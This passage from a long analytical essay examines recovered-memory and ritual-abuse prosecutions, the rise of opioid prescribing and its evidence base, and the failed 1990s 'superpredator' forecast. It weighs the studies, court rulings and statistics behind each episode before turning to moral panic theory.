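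Researchers on the other side have implanted memories of more serious events. Drouin's team describes a study by Porter and colleagues in which 26 percent of 77 students came to report a complete memory of an event such as a serious animal attack or accident. Shaw and Porter later reported that 70 percent of the students they told about a fictitious teenage crime came to remember committing it. When Wade and colleagues recoded the interviews to separate remembering from accepting the story, the figure fell to between 26 and 30 percent. Wade and colleagues also argue that suggestion can be stronger in real cases than in a laboratory, since a patient in therapy might face it for years, while a typical experiment has three sessions.

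Researchers cannot ethically implant memories of abuse to settle this. The objection is strong when a child makes an accusation without prompting, but much weaker for Michaels, where the interviewers supplied sexual content that children could not otherwise have imagined. Prosecutors, a judge and a jury also failed to screen out that case. For adults, the experiments show that a vivid recovered memory need not be true, but they cannot show what share of such memories are false. *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* treats memories of events that never happened as only the least valid kind of recovered memory, which leaves room for people who forgot real abuse and later remembered it.

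### Looking for the cults

The claim that organized cults were abusing and killing children was easier to test, because crimes on that scale should leave bodies, missing persons and defectors. Kenneth Lanning, an FBI specialist in crimes against children, at first tended to believe the reports. By 1992, after advising on many such cases, he told investigators that he knew of no evidence corroborating a large satanic conspiracy.

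The British government commissioned the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine to examine cases in Britain. Her 1994 report found no evidence of satanic abuse, though in a few cases an abuser had used rituals to frighten or control children. Gail Goodman and her colleagues surveyed American therapists, police, prosecutors and social workers for a federal agency. They reported the same year that they had found lone abusers who used religious or occult trappings, but no convincing case of an organized satanic network. A small number of therapists accounted for a large share of the reports, which is hard to explain if the cults were widespread.

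### Lawsuits and exonerations

Families and former patients began to sue therapists. In 1994 a California jury found for Gary Ramona, whose daughter had accused him of abuse after therapy. It concluded that her therapists had negligently reinforced false memories. Patricia Burgus, who had come to believe during psychiatric treatment that she belonged to a satanic cult, received a large settlement from a Chicago hospital and her doctors in 1997. A settlement does not prove what happened during treatment, but such cases gave insurers and hospitals a financial reason to discourage such treatment.

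Criminal courts moved more slowly, partly because they are reluctant to reopen final convictions. Fran and Dan Keller, who had run a day-care center in Texas, went to prison in 1992 and were released in 2013, after the doctor who had testified to physical injury said he had been mistaken. Prosecutors formally accepted their innocence in 2017. In 2016, Texas's highest criminal court declared four San Antonio women innocent in a case from the 1990s. A medical expert had also testified in that case and later withdrawn the testimony. In Massachusetts, Gerald Amirault was released on parole in 2004 with his conviction intact.

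### Cheit's objection

Many writers now describe the whole episode as a witch hunt or, in sociologists' terms, a moral panic. Ross Cheit, a political scientist at Brown University, disputes this in *The Witch-Hunt Narrative* (2014), for which he spent years reading trial records. He accepts that interviewers made serious mistakes and that the McMartin case grew far beyond its evidence. But he argues that journalists and defense experts generalized from a few bad cases and left out evidence that pointed to guilt, such as medical findings and what children said before any formal interview. He fears courts have again become too ready to disbelieve children.

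One of Cheit's main examples is Frank Fuster, who received a life sentence in Florida in 1985. Fuster's young son had tested positive for a sexually transmitted infection, and his wife testified against him. James Wood, Debbie Nathan and other critics answered that the laboratory test could confuse the infection with harmless bacteria and that the wife had changed her account after months of pressure in jail. They also accused Cheit of leaving out facts that favored defendants, much the same charge he had made against earlier writers.

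Cheit's point has some force even in the Michaels case. The first boy's remark was spontaneous, and the New Jersey court said that spontaneous recollections are generally the most reliable. The court ruled only that the interviews had probably made the children's evidence unreliable; it did not find Michaels innocent. But the boy's remark was about having his temperature taken, and the accusations of sexual abuse came later, from children whom investigators had questioned improperly. Investigators did not record the earliest interviews and destroyed some of the original notes, so nobody can check what the other children first said.

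## Pain as the fifth vital sign: citation counts, trials and comparisons of states

Many child-protection workers in the 1980s held that adults must believe a child who reports abuse. In the 1990s pain specialists asked doctors to place similar trust in patients who report pain, and they too were responding to real neglect. *At a Crossroads*, a review of American opioid policy, describes critics who complained that hospitals failed to recognize pain or treat it properly, and who asked why doctors reserved opioids such as morphine and oxycodone for people with cancer when others also had lasting pain.

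The moral claim was that a doctor who leaves pain untreated wrongs the patient. In campaign text reprinted in Psychology of Pain's *APS* (2006), the American Pain Society urged clinicians to tell patients that they "deserve to have their pain evaluated" and not to make them ask for relief as a favor. According to a hostile opinion piece in Medical Economics, failing to comply came to seem "tantamount to patient abuse and battery".

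Campaigners paired this moral claim with a factual one, that patients who take opioids for pain rarely become addicted. The moral claim does not depend on the factual one, since pain is bad whether or not opioids are safe. But if opioids were safe, doctors had little reason to withhold them.

### From a speech to a hospital standard

James Campbell, the society's president, proposed in 1995 or 1996 (accounts differ) that doctors treat pain as a fifth vital sign, alongside pulse, blood pressure, temperature and breathing. If doctors assessed pain "with the same zeal", he said, patients would have a much better chance of proper treatment (quoted in ACP Hospitalist, 2014). The comparison is weak because a nurse can't measure pain like a pulse and has to rely on the patient's report. *Pain as the fifth vital sign* explains that the idea required clinicians to accept that report and act on it.

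The Veterans Health Administration made pain a national priority in 1998, and in 1999 it began requiring a pain score from 0 to 10 at every visit. California passed a law on pain assessment the same year. In 2001, about six years after the speech that introduced the idea, the Joint Commission issued national standards that required hospitals to assess pain. The commission is a private body that accredits nearly 21,000 American health care organizations.

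Critics later blamed the commission for the rise in prescribing. Its executive vice president, David Baker, replied in *Dismantling the opioid crisis* (2019) that it had not invented the fifth vital sign. He had said in a 2016 statement, reported by the American Hospital Association, that the standards never required drugs. But a critic in Physician's Weekly found that a monograph the commission produced with the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry group, mentioned pain as the fifth vital sign five times. The monograph also described the risk of addiction as unknown but "thought to be quite low".

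The standards put pressure on busy doctors to respond to pain scores, and a prescription was often the quickest response, though the standards contained no instruction to prescribe opioids. They came too late to have started the crisis, because reports of widespread OxyContin abuse had appeared by 2000.

### The manufacturer's part

Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin in January 1996. Each pill held a large dose of oxycodone meant to act over twelve hours, but crushing the pill released the whole dose at once. The original label, approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), stated that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", and Purdue based its early marketing on that sentence.

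*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the marketing, based on internal company documents released after lawsuits. Purdue sent sales representatives to family doctors and promoted OxyContin for chronic pain not caused by cancer, a market that opioid makers had barely entered. It doubled its sales force between 1996 and 2001. Over those years OxyContin prescriptions rose from about 317,000 to 7.2 million a year, and revenue rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000.

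Purdue also paid for conferences and courses on pain. A 2003 report by Congress's audit office found that these included training for hospital staff on meeting the Joint Commission's new standards. Manufacturers also used the campaign's moral language. According to *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis*, the industry deliberately marketed opioids to veterans, and *Exit Wounds*, a 2009 guide for them, presented the drugs as something people in pain deserved.

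People were complaining about untreated pain before OxyContin existed, so Purdue did not create the moral concern. It sold a drug that seemed to address the concern, and spent heavily to persuade doctors that the drug was safe.

### Five sentences from 1980

A letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick in the New England Journal of Medicine was part of the evidence for safety. They checked the files of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. They found four "reasonably well documented" cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, only one of them major. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history.

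Four cases in 11,882 is about 1 in 3,000. That may be the correct rate for addiction that hospital staff noticed and recorded. But the patients took the drugs in the hospital, and the letter reported no follow-up after they went home, so the rate could not be used to predict what would happen to someone who took oxycodone at home every day for years. Purdue's marketing nevertheless relied heavily on the letter to claim that the risk was "much less than one percent". Later reviews found much higher rates among patients on long-term treatment, though the estimates vary with how researchers define addiction.

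Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, traced every citation of the letter up to March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article had described the letter's findings.

| Citations of the 1980 letter | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All citing articles | 608 | 100% |
| Cited it as evidence that addiction was rare | 439 | 72.2% |
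| Did not mention that the patients were in hospital | 491 | 80.8% |

Eleven other letters the journal published at about the same time received a median of 11 citations. Citations of Porter and Jick increased markedly after OxyContin came on the market. Some authors who cited the letter greatly overstated its findings. One, quoted by CBS News, wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

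Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the crisis by easing doctors' fears. David Juurlink, who led the work, told CBS that the letter was the key piece of literature that helped manufacturers win doctors over. The citation count is good evidence that medical authors repeated a claim without checking it, but much weaker evidence that the letter changed what doctors prescribed, because few doctors choose a drug by looking up citations. The timing also suggests that the letter's fame was as much a result of the marketing as a help to it.

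Jick came to regret how others had used his work, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis*. The journal added a warning to the letter in 2017, a step that Becker, in a BMJ editorial, calls unprecedented.

### Did pain scores improve care?

Recording pain as the fifth vital sign was supposed to get more patients treated. At one veterans' medical center, researchers compared 300 randomly chosen visits from before pain scores became compulsory with 300 from after. Doctors recorded their own assessment of pain at 49.3 percent of visits before the change and 48.7 percent after. They started a new painkiller at 8.7 percent of visits before and 11.0 percent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 79 patients who reported substantial pain after the change, 52 percent received no new treatment at that visit.

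These results count against both critics and supporters of the scores. At least in that clinic, recording a number did not improve how doctors treated pain or lead them to prescribe more painkillers. But the study covered only 15 clinicians, and with 300 visits in each group it could have missed a rise of about 7 percentage points in new painkiller prescriptions, which would have nearly doubled the original rate. *Cancer pain assessment and management* reports that other researchers have also mostly failed to show that the scores improved treatment.

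### A twelve-month trial

Long-term opioid treatment became standard before anyone had tested it in a long randomized trial. The first strong test was the SPACE trial, which Krebs, Gravely and colleagues (2018) reported in *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function*. They recruited 240 patients from veterans' clinics in and around Minneapolis who had had moderate to severe back pain, or pain from hip or knee arthritis, for at least six months despite taking painkillers. They randomly assigned each patient to take either opioids or other drugs.

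In both groups, a pharmacist saw or phoned each patient regularly and changed the drug or the dose until pain and function improved. The opioid group began with fast-acting drugs such as morphine and could move up to long-acting pills or fentanyl patches. The other group began with acetaminophen or anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen and could move on to nerve-pain drugs.

After a year, pain interfered with the lives of the two groups almost equally. On a scale of 0 to 10, where lower is better, the opioid group averaged 3.4 and the other group 3.3. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.5 points in favor of opioids to 0.7 points against them. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of one point would matter to patients, so an average benefit large enough to matter is unlikely.

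Pain was slightly worse on opioids, at 4.0 compared with 3.5. Patients on opioids also reported about twice as many side effects, an average of 1.8 compared with 0.9.

The patients knew which drugs they were taking, which can distort answers about pain. If anything, disappointment would probably have worsened the non-opioid group's reported results, since 37 percent of that group had hoped for opioids, compared with 21 percent of the opioid group. A more serious problem is that the last treatment step for the non-opioid group included tramadol, a weak opioid.

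The trial also excluded people with active addiction and was too small to measure how often opioids cause addiction. It is strong evidence against starting opioids for these conditions, but it does not show what happens when a doctor takes patients off them, because it excluded anyone already on long-term opioids.

### What five states' prescription forms revealed

OxyContin went on sale nationwide at the same time, while doctors were changing their views on pain and some regions were in economic decline. Simply comparing places that used a lot of OxyContin with places that used little would not show the drug's effect, because places with more pain or addiction might have bought more of it.

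Alpert and colleagues used an old paperwork rule to get around this problem. In 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs on special triplicate forms, with one copy for the doctor, one for the pharmacy and one for a state agency. Doctors disliked the extra work and feared questions from the government. In 2001, only 57.6 percent of California's doctors ordered the forms, so the rest could not prescribe these drugs.

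Purdue knew this from focus groups before the launch, which found little enthusiasm for OxyContin among doctors in states with the forms. The researchers it had hired recommended promoting the drug only in other states. By 2000 those states received more than two and a half times as much OxyContin per person as the states with the forms.

California had introduced its forms in 1939 and the other four states theirs between 1961 and 1982, all before OxyContin went on sale. The forms therefore created a difference in exposure to the drug that did not depend on demand for it in each state. The researchers then used the difference-in-differences method to compare the change in overdose deaths in the two groups of states.

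Before 1996, overdose deaths followed similar trends in both groups, and the five states had higher rates. Within a few years of the launch, the states without the forms had higher rates. The table gives the estimated extra deaths in those states, relative to the rate they would have had with the forms.

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year | Increase over the expected rate |
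|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

The 31 percent is the estimated effect, 1.29, divided by the expected rate, 4.17. The researchers calculated the expected rate by subtracting the estimated effect from the actual rate in those states, 5.46.

The researchers checked whether some other difference between the states might have caused the gap. Hydrocodone, another popular opioid, was mostly exempt from the triplicate rules, and both groups of states used nearly the same amount of it. If people in the five states had simply wanted fewer painkillers, they should have used less hydrocodone too. The result also held in comparisons of only large states and of only big cities. No other set of five states had such slow growth in overdose deaths in all three periods.

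The effect of Purdue's marketing is harder to separate from that of the forms themselves, which might have taught doctors lasting caution. Indiana and Michigan had also required triplicate forms but dropped them in 1994, and their overdose deaths grew almost exactly as fast as in states that had never had the forms. Past use of the forms was evidently not enough to protect a state; they had to be in place when Purdue decided where to sell. The five states that still had them at that point had all dropped them by 2004, yet the gap kept widening, perhaps because sales representatives concentrated on the doctors who already prescribed the most.

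This last step is less secure than the rest. Two states are a small sample, and the researchers had no figures for Purdue's early spending by state, so they relied on the company's plans and on its payments to doctors in 2013–2016, which were 44 to 71 percent higher per person in the states without the forms. Idaho also fits poorly, because it took up OxyContin faster than the other four, yet its overdose deaths grew slowly.

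The figures after 2013 are also harder to interpret, because illegally made fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, spread first through the eastern drug trade. Geography may therefore explain part of the advantage of California and Texas. But the estimates held after adjustment for regional trends, and New York and Illinois also did better than most of their neighbors.

The study estimates that the other states would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths through 2017 if they had required the forms in 1996. A rougher calculation attributes 79 percent of the national rise to OxyContin's introduction and marketing, counting later deaths from heroin and fentanyl as indirect consequences. The study did not estimate how much pain the drug relieved.

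The belief that pain demanded treatment seems to have been far more dangerous where a company was also marketing OxyContin aggressively. Doctors in New York and Texas could read the same journals as doctors in Ohio, and their hospitals had to meet the same Joint Commission standards, yet deaths rose much more slowly in the five states.

### Lawsuits and new rules

In 2001 the FDA removed the claim about reduced abuse from OxyContin's label, but the label's new wording widened the market for long-term use. In 2007 Purdue and three executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about addiction, and the company paid more than $600 million, about a fifth of OxyContin's 2010 revenue.

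Thousands of state and local governments later sued opioid makers and distributors. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. In 2020 it agreed to an $8.3 billion settlement with the federal government, most of which it could not pay. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a bankruptcy plan that would have shielded the Sackler family, Purdue's owners, from further lawsuits. A judge approved a revised plan in November 2025.

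Medical opinion turned more sharply in 2016. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to prefer other treatments to opioids for chronic pain, and to avoid high opioid doses or justify them carefully. The American Medical Association dropped its support for pain as a vital sign. The Joint Commission rewrote its pain standards. According to Baker, they now call for better access to non-drug treatment and for monitoring of opioid prescribing. Hospitals had to comply by January 2018, and the commission now considers a numerical pain score inadequate on its own.

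### Why deaths kept rising

American pharmacies filled about 76 million opioid prescriptions in 1991 and nearly 220 million in 2011, according to Medical Economics. Prescribing began to fall soon afterwards, but deaths did not, and opioid overdoses killed 47,600 people in 2017. Overdose deaths from all drugs stayed near their peak through 2023 and fell sharply only in 2024.

One reason is that people already dependent on opioids still needed them. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush. Earlier studies by some of Alpert's team found that heroin deaths then rose fastest in states where people had misused OxyContin most. Until 2010 the gap in overdose deaths between states with and without triplicate forms had come almost entirely from prescription drugs. After that a gap opened in heroin deaths, and from 2014 in fentanyl deaths, as dealers mixed fentanyl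 into heroin and users could no longer tell how strong a dose was.

The reformulation of OxyContin may not fully explain the move to heroin. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) distinguished metropolitan areas with high OxyContin use from those with high oxycodone use. Heroin deaths rose by about 0.7 per 100,000 more in the high-oxycodone areas than elsewhere, but by only 0.3 more in the high-OxyContin areas. The difference between these estimates could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests a broader dependence on oxycodone, of which OxyContin was only one brand.

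Prescribing fewer opioids should reduce the number of patients who become dependent, but this takes years to show, while people who lose their supply may turn to street drugs within weeks. A rise in deaths therefore does not show that doctors were wrong to prescribe less to new patients. The fall in deaths in 2024 is also poor evidence that they were right, because it came more than a decade after prescribing peaked.

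### Patients whose doses were cut

The 2016 guideline was voluntary and mainly concerned starting treatment, but insurers, pharmacies and some states turned its cautions about dose into firm limits. Many doctors reduced or stopped opioids for patients who had taken them for years. In 2019 the guideline's authors warned against using it this way, and the FDA warned that stopping opioids suddenly could lead to withdrawal, severe pain and suicide.

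Most of the evidence on these patients comes from existing medical records. Elizabeth Oliva and colleagues (2020) studied veterans taking opioids and found that deaths from overdose or suicide rose after treatment stopped. The danger was greater for those who had taken the drugs longer. Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) used insurance records to follow patients on stable, fairly high doses. Overdoses and mental health crises were more common after a dose reduction than without one, and faster reductions carried more risk.

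Researchers could not assign treatment at random in either study. A doctor may cut a dose because a patient has started drinking, seems depressed or is misusing the pills, and such a patient is already in more danger. The researchers adjusted for the problems in the records, but a doctor's private worries usually don't appear there.

Marc Larochelle and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this problem by designing their analysis to resemble a randomized trial. They excluded patients with signs of misuse and compared gradual reduction, sudden stopping and an unchanged dose from a common starting point. Patients whose doses were gradually reduced had slightly more overdoses and suicides than those whose doses were unchanged. Unrecorded differences between patients could still explain some of the increase. But if compulsory reductions made patients safer in the short term, there should have been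 fewer overdoses and suicides after gradual reduction.

The CDC revised its guideline in 2022. It removed the specific dose thresholds from its main recommendations, warned against treating the advice as a rigid rule, and told doctors to weigh the risks of reducing a dose against those of continuing it. It now advises against stopping long-term opioids abruptly unless the patient's life is in danger.

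## Juvenile superpredators: a forecast tested by arrests

The forecast of juvenile "superpredators" was easier to test than the claims made for opioids because it included a number and a date. Arrest records contradicted it within five years.

The fear began with a real surge in killing. The rate at which 14- to 17-year-olds committed homicide rose from about 10 per 100,000 in 1985 to about 30 in 1993, according to a brief that 46 academics submitted to the Supreme Court (Fagan, Baskin and colleagues, 2012, *Brief of Jeffrey Fagan et al. as Amici Curiae*). In November 1995 John DiIulio, a political scientist at Princeton, blamed the rise on "moral poverty" in *The Coming of the Super-Predators*, an essay in the Weekly Standard magazine. He meant growing up without loving, capable adults who teach right from wrong. He wrote that the worst of these boys had no concept of the future, put no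 value on their victims' lives and feared neither arrest nor prison.

His evidence about their character came largely from prosecutors, police officers, adult prisoners and interviews by other researchers. He had stopped doing research inside juvenile lock-ups a few years earlier because he found the children too frightening and depressing to study. He expected the trouble to be worst in black inner-city neighborhoods. In 1996 he wrote that as many as half of the superpredators could be young black males (quoted in Retro Report's *Combating the Myth of the Superpredator*).

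The moral conclusion depended on that description. Juvenile courts are more lenient than adult courts partly because children can change, so a child who could not change seemed to have no claim to leniency. DiIulio told the Los Angeles Times, in *The Crime Doctor Is In*, that the new street criminals could not be deterred and could "only be incapacitated". In his essay, he estimated that the country would need to lock up at least 150,000 juveniles, compared with nearly 58,000 in 1991. In January 1996, Newsweek asked whether to "cage the new breed of vicious kids", according to *Children and Violence* in Nieman Reports.

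People could accept the forecast without accepting that remedy. The criminologist James Alan Fox also predicted a wave of teenage violence, but Time's *Now for the Bad News* reports that he wanted better schools and after-school programs. DiIulio himself favored tougher prosecution but opposed deep cuts in social programs, and ended his essay with the slogan "Build churches, not jails".

### Six percent of what?

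DiIulio took his key number from a study of about 10,000 boys born in 1945 who grew up in Philadelphia. By his account, 6 percent of them had committed five or more crimes before they turned 18, and this small group was responsible for over half of the serious crimes. The political scientist James Q. Wilson and others had combined that share with population figures. By 2000 the country would have 500,000 more boys aged 14 to 17, so

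500,000 × 0.06 = 30,000

DiIulio predicted at least 30,000 more "murderers, rapists, and muggers". He added that each generation of boys who committed such crimes was about three times as dangerous as the last, citing Philadelphia boys born in 1958 as an example.

By 1996 he was also predicting 270,000 more young predators by 2010 than in 1990. Franklin Zimring, a law professor at Berkeley, took this figure apart that August in *Crying Wolf Over Teen Demons*, an article in the Los Angeles Times. Demographers expected the number of boys under 18 to grow from 32 million to 36.5 million, and 6 percent of the extra 4.5 million is 270,000. But if 6 percent of all boys are superpredators, the country already had

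32,000,000 × 0.06 = 1,920,000

That was almost twice the number of children referred to juvenile court the year before. Another 270,000 would have increased the total by only 14 percent. The method also counted babies, so more of the predicted superpredators would be under 6 in 2010 than over 13, although 93 percent of juvenile arrests for violence occur after age 13.

Zimring's point about toddlers does not affect the smaller forecast, which counted only teenagers, but his other objection weakens both. The Philadelphia study included a boy in the 6 percent if he had five or more contacts with the police for any cause, and many of these boys had never been violent. In similar studies of smaller cities, the boys with the most police contacts had committed almost no life-threatening violence. Multiplying the number of extra boys by 6 percent therefore roughly estimates how many would often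 be in trouble with the police, not how many would rob or kill.

The share also varied between studies. The Hoover Institution describes a national sample of 1,725 boys and girls in which just under 2 percent committed half of the serious crimes.

### What the arrest records showed

Police made about 3,800 juvenile arrests for murder in 1993 and about 1,400 in 1999, according to the Justice Department report *Juvenile Arrests 1999* (Snyder, 2000). The juvenile population grew 8 percent over those years, which would have raised the 1999 figure to about 4,100 if the arrest rate had stayed at its 1993 level. Instead, the rate fell 68 percent, to its lowest level since the 1960s. The juvenile arrest rate for all serious violent crime fell 36 percent from its 1994 peak.

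Juvenile murder arrests therefore peaked two years before DiIulio's essay appeared. His figures on the teenage murder rate ended in 1992. Overall crime was also falling, but City Journal's *Don't Drop Your Guard Yet* reported his warning that the decline was mainly a demographic lull.

Arrest counts measure crime imperfectly. Snyder explains that one crime can lead to several arrests, especially among juveniles, who often offend in groups, and that one arrest can cover several crimes. Police practice also affects the counts. Education Week's *Author Says Fear Of Youth Crime Outstrips the Facts* (1999) reports Zimring's view that part of the earlier rise in violent youth crime came from police reporting it more aggressively. These problems are smaller for murder, which police almost always learn about. Surveys of crime victims, which do not depend on arrests, also put serious juvenile violence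 after the mid-1990s at about the level of the previous generation.

Between 1995 and 1999, murder arrests fell 56 percent for juveniles and 25 percent for adults. An exceptionally violent generation would have produced the opposite pattern.

Fagan and colleagues also describe a more direct test of whether these children were a new type. If they were, they should have stayed unusually violent as they grew up, and people born earlier should have been less affected. If the circumstances of the time were the cause, violence should have risen and fallen in the same years for people of different ages. Researchers compared black males born in 1969, 1974, 1977 and 1981. They used the rate at which each group was murdered because it closely follows the rate at which its members kill. Every group had high rates during the surge, and by 1998 each had returned to the lower levels that the oldest group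 had experienced before the surge.

That pattern fits the explanations many criminologists preferred for the surge, namely guns, gangs and the drug trade. It is strong evidence against the claim that a new kind of child had emerged. It does not show that the surge was imaginary, or that the Philadelphia researchers were wrong to find that a few boys commit a large share of crime.

### Did tougher laws prevent the wave?

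A forecast can fail because people acted on it. Zimring anticipated this defense in 1996 and called it "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose" because alarmists could claim to be right if crime rose and credit their policies if it fell. When the 1999 figures came out, Attorney General Janet Reno did give part of the credit to "strengthened juvenile justice systems" in the Justice Department's *Youth Murder Arrest Rate Lowest Since 1960's*.

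Comparisons between states give her claim little support. From 1997 to 2007, Texas greatly increased the number of juveniles it locked up and California reduced it, yet juvenile crime followed much the same course in both. In the states that cut juvenile confinement most, violent juvenile crime fell slightly more than average. Homicide rates did not fall sooner or further in states that sentenced many juveniles to life without parole than in states that sentenced few or none.

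Older laws offered better natural experiments. In 1978 New York began trying 13-year-olds as adults for murder and 14-year-olds for several other violent crimes. Researchers tracked arrests in these age groups from four years before the law to six years after it, and compared them with arrests of the same age groups in Philadelphia and of slightly older offenders in New York. They found no effect on serious juvenile crime. A study of a similar 1981 Idaho law also found no effect.

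These findings come from a brief written to persuade a court, and some are weaker than others. A state may close juvenile prisons because crime is already falling, which would make leniency look more effective than it is. The New York and Idaho laws also came well before the surge. But if adult penalties had prevented a huge crime wave, the states that used them least should have had some of it.

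Arrest figures cannot settle whether a 14-year-old who kills deserves an adult sentence, because that depends on how responsible a child is for his actions, not on how many children kill.

### Transfer laws and regrets

The usual way to punish a juvenile as an adult is to transfer the case from juvenile court to adult criminal court. A judge may order the transfer, a prosecutor may file directly in adult court, or a statute may require adult trial for certain crimes. Confinement ordered by a juvenile court normally ends by early adulthood, whereas an adult court can impose a life sentence.

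Fagan and colleagues report that 45 states adopted or changed laws between 1992 and 1997 to make it easier to prosecute juveniles as adults. Some states allowed this from age 10. Thirteen states also introduced or revised mandatory minimum sentences for juveniles between 1992 and 1995. The Violent Youth Predator Act of 1996, a bill in Congress, did not pass.

The superpredator theory cannot have caused all of this. By the end of 1995, when the word was only beginning to spread, 48 states had changed their laws on violent or serious juvenile crime. Their legislators were responding to the surge itself and to a few notorious crimes. The forecast probably did more to prolong the campaign, by giving politicians a reason to keep toughening the law after arrests had started to fall.

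DiIulio had doubts early. He told National Public Radio in the summer of 1996 that the word had "gotten away from me", according to The Marshall Project's *Superpredator* (2020). *Superpredator* also found that most press mentions used the word uncritically. DiIulio later said he had changed his mind while praying at Mass on Palm Sunday that year, but in July he was still warning Wall Street Journal readers about the growing threat of "juvenile super-predators".

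In 2001, when he was about to run a White House office for religious charities, DiIulio said he wished he had argued for preventing crime. "Thank God we were wrong," he said of the forecast in an interview reported in *As Ex-Theorist on Young 'Superpredators,' Bush Aide Has Regrets* (Becker, 2001). But he defended the data he had used and denied any responsibility for teenagers going to prison. In January 2012 he, Wilson, Fox and Zimring signed the academics' brief, which calls the superpredator a myth. Fox, who says he never used the word, still makes no apologies for his warnings and told the Marshall Project that forecasts are "sometimes wrong".

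The public was slow to notice that juvenile crime had fallen, according to polls mentioned in News On 6's *Juvenile murder rate down 68 percent from 1993 to 33-year low*. Punishment also fell more slowly than crime. The share of juveniles in custody fell by 24 percent between 1997 and 2007, much less than the murder arrest rate had fallen in six years, and most of the new transfer laws remained.

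### From Roper to Jones

The Supreme Court limited, one at a time, the harshest sentences for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime.

| Case | Year | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Roper v. Simmons | 2005 | No death penalty |
| Graham v. Florida | 2010 | No life without parole for crimes other than homicide |
| Miller v. Alabama | 2012 | No mandatory life without parole, even for murder |
| Montgomery v. Louisiana | 2016 | Miller also covers people sentenced before 2012 |
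| Jones v. Mississippi | 2021 | A judge may impose life without parole without finding that the offender can never reform |

*Homicide and Criminal Maturity of Juvenile Offenders* summarizes the Court's main reasons, which were that juveniles have less mature judgment than adults, are more easily influenced and are more capable of change. These reasons apply to young people in general, so the rulings did not depend on how many of them were committing murder. But the third reason contradicts the idea of a child beyond reform. The academics' brief supported this reason with research showing that most antisocial youths outgrow their behavior, often with the help of a job or a marriage.

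By the time of Miller, juvenile murder arrests had been low for more than a decade. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in his dissent that nearly 2,500 prisoners were serving life without parole for murders they had committed as juveniles. Many could not seek a new sentence until Montgomery, four years later.

Evan Miller, who was 14 at the time of his crime, won the 2012 Supreme Court case that bears his name, but in 2021 an Alabama judge considered his youth, as the ruling required, and sentenced him to life without parole again. Jones, decided the same month, confirmed that judges had wide discretion. More than half of the states have gone further than the Court and abolished life without parole for juveniles. Still, many mandatory minimum terms from the 1980s and 1990s remained in force after the Miller ruling, according to Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*.

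### Adult courts again

Juvenile arrests fell sharply in 2020, at the start of the pandemic, but some serious youth crimes then increased, especially those involving guns and car theft. By 2022 and 2023, the main measures of youth crime were rising for the first time since the 1990s, according to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *What Juvenile Justice Data Reveal*.

Several legislatures responded by sending more minors to adult court. In April 2024 Louisiana went back to treating every 17-year-old accused of a crime as an adult, undoing a reform it had passed in 2016. Supporters said the juvenile system was too lenient with violent teenagers and unfair to their victims. North Carolina followed that December with a narrower law, which starts the cases of 16- and 17-year-olds charged with the most serious felonies in adult court. Its supporters argued that most of these cases ended up there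 anyway, so the change would save time. In September 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to lower the age at which prosecutors in Washington, D.C. can try minors as adults for certain violent crimes from 16 to 14. Its backers pointed to robberies and carjackings by teenagers.

None of these arguments relied on a forecast or a new type of child, since the crimes had already happened. But the increase was small by the standards of the 1990s. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025) reports that the juvenile arrest rate for violent crime in 2024 was 75 percent below its 1994 peak and 16 percent below its 2019 level. The Casey Foundation dates the renewed fall in crime to 2023, before either state's law took effect, so those laws cannot have started it. Its survey of local detention centers found that youth admissions at the end of 2025 were nearly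 30 percent below their pre-pandemic level.

Louisiana's legislators also wanted more freedom to send children under 17 to adult court, which required an amendment to the state constitution. Voters rejected the amendment in March 2025.

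## Moral panic theory and studies of press coverage

Sociologists often classify the superpredator scare and the ritual abuse prosecutions as moral panics. A moral panic is a surge of concern and hostility toward a supposed threat, out of proportion to the measured danger. In most versions of the theory, the press plays a large part in producing the panic.

Stanley Cohen developed the idea of moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted when two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, caused disturbances in seaside towns in the early 1960s. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, quotes Cohen's description of the sequence, which begins when a person, group or event comes to seem a threat to society's values. The mass media portray it in a stereotyped way, editors, bishops and politicians take a stand, and accredited experts offer diagnoses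 and solutions. The trouble then fades or gets worse, and the episode may lead to new laws. Cohen called the people cast as the threat "folk devils". He also thought publicity and heavier policing could harden them or attract imitators, though he later conceded this does not always happen.

In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda reduced the theory to five criteria. Some conduct arouses concern, people become hostile to those they hold responsible, and a broad consensus forms that the threat is serious. The reaction is disproportionate to the danger. It is also volatile, so it flares up suddenly and can die down just as fast. Garland thinks this list omits an essential part of Cohen's account, the belief that the trouble is a symptom of wider moral decay. John DiIulio expressed that belief in his essay on superpredators when he blamed teenage killings on "moral poverty".

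### Who starts a panic

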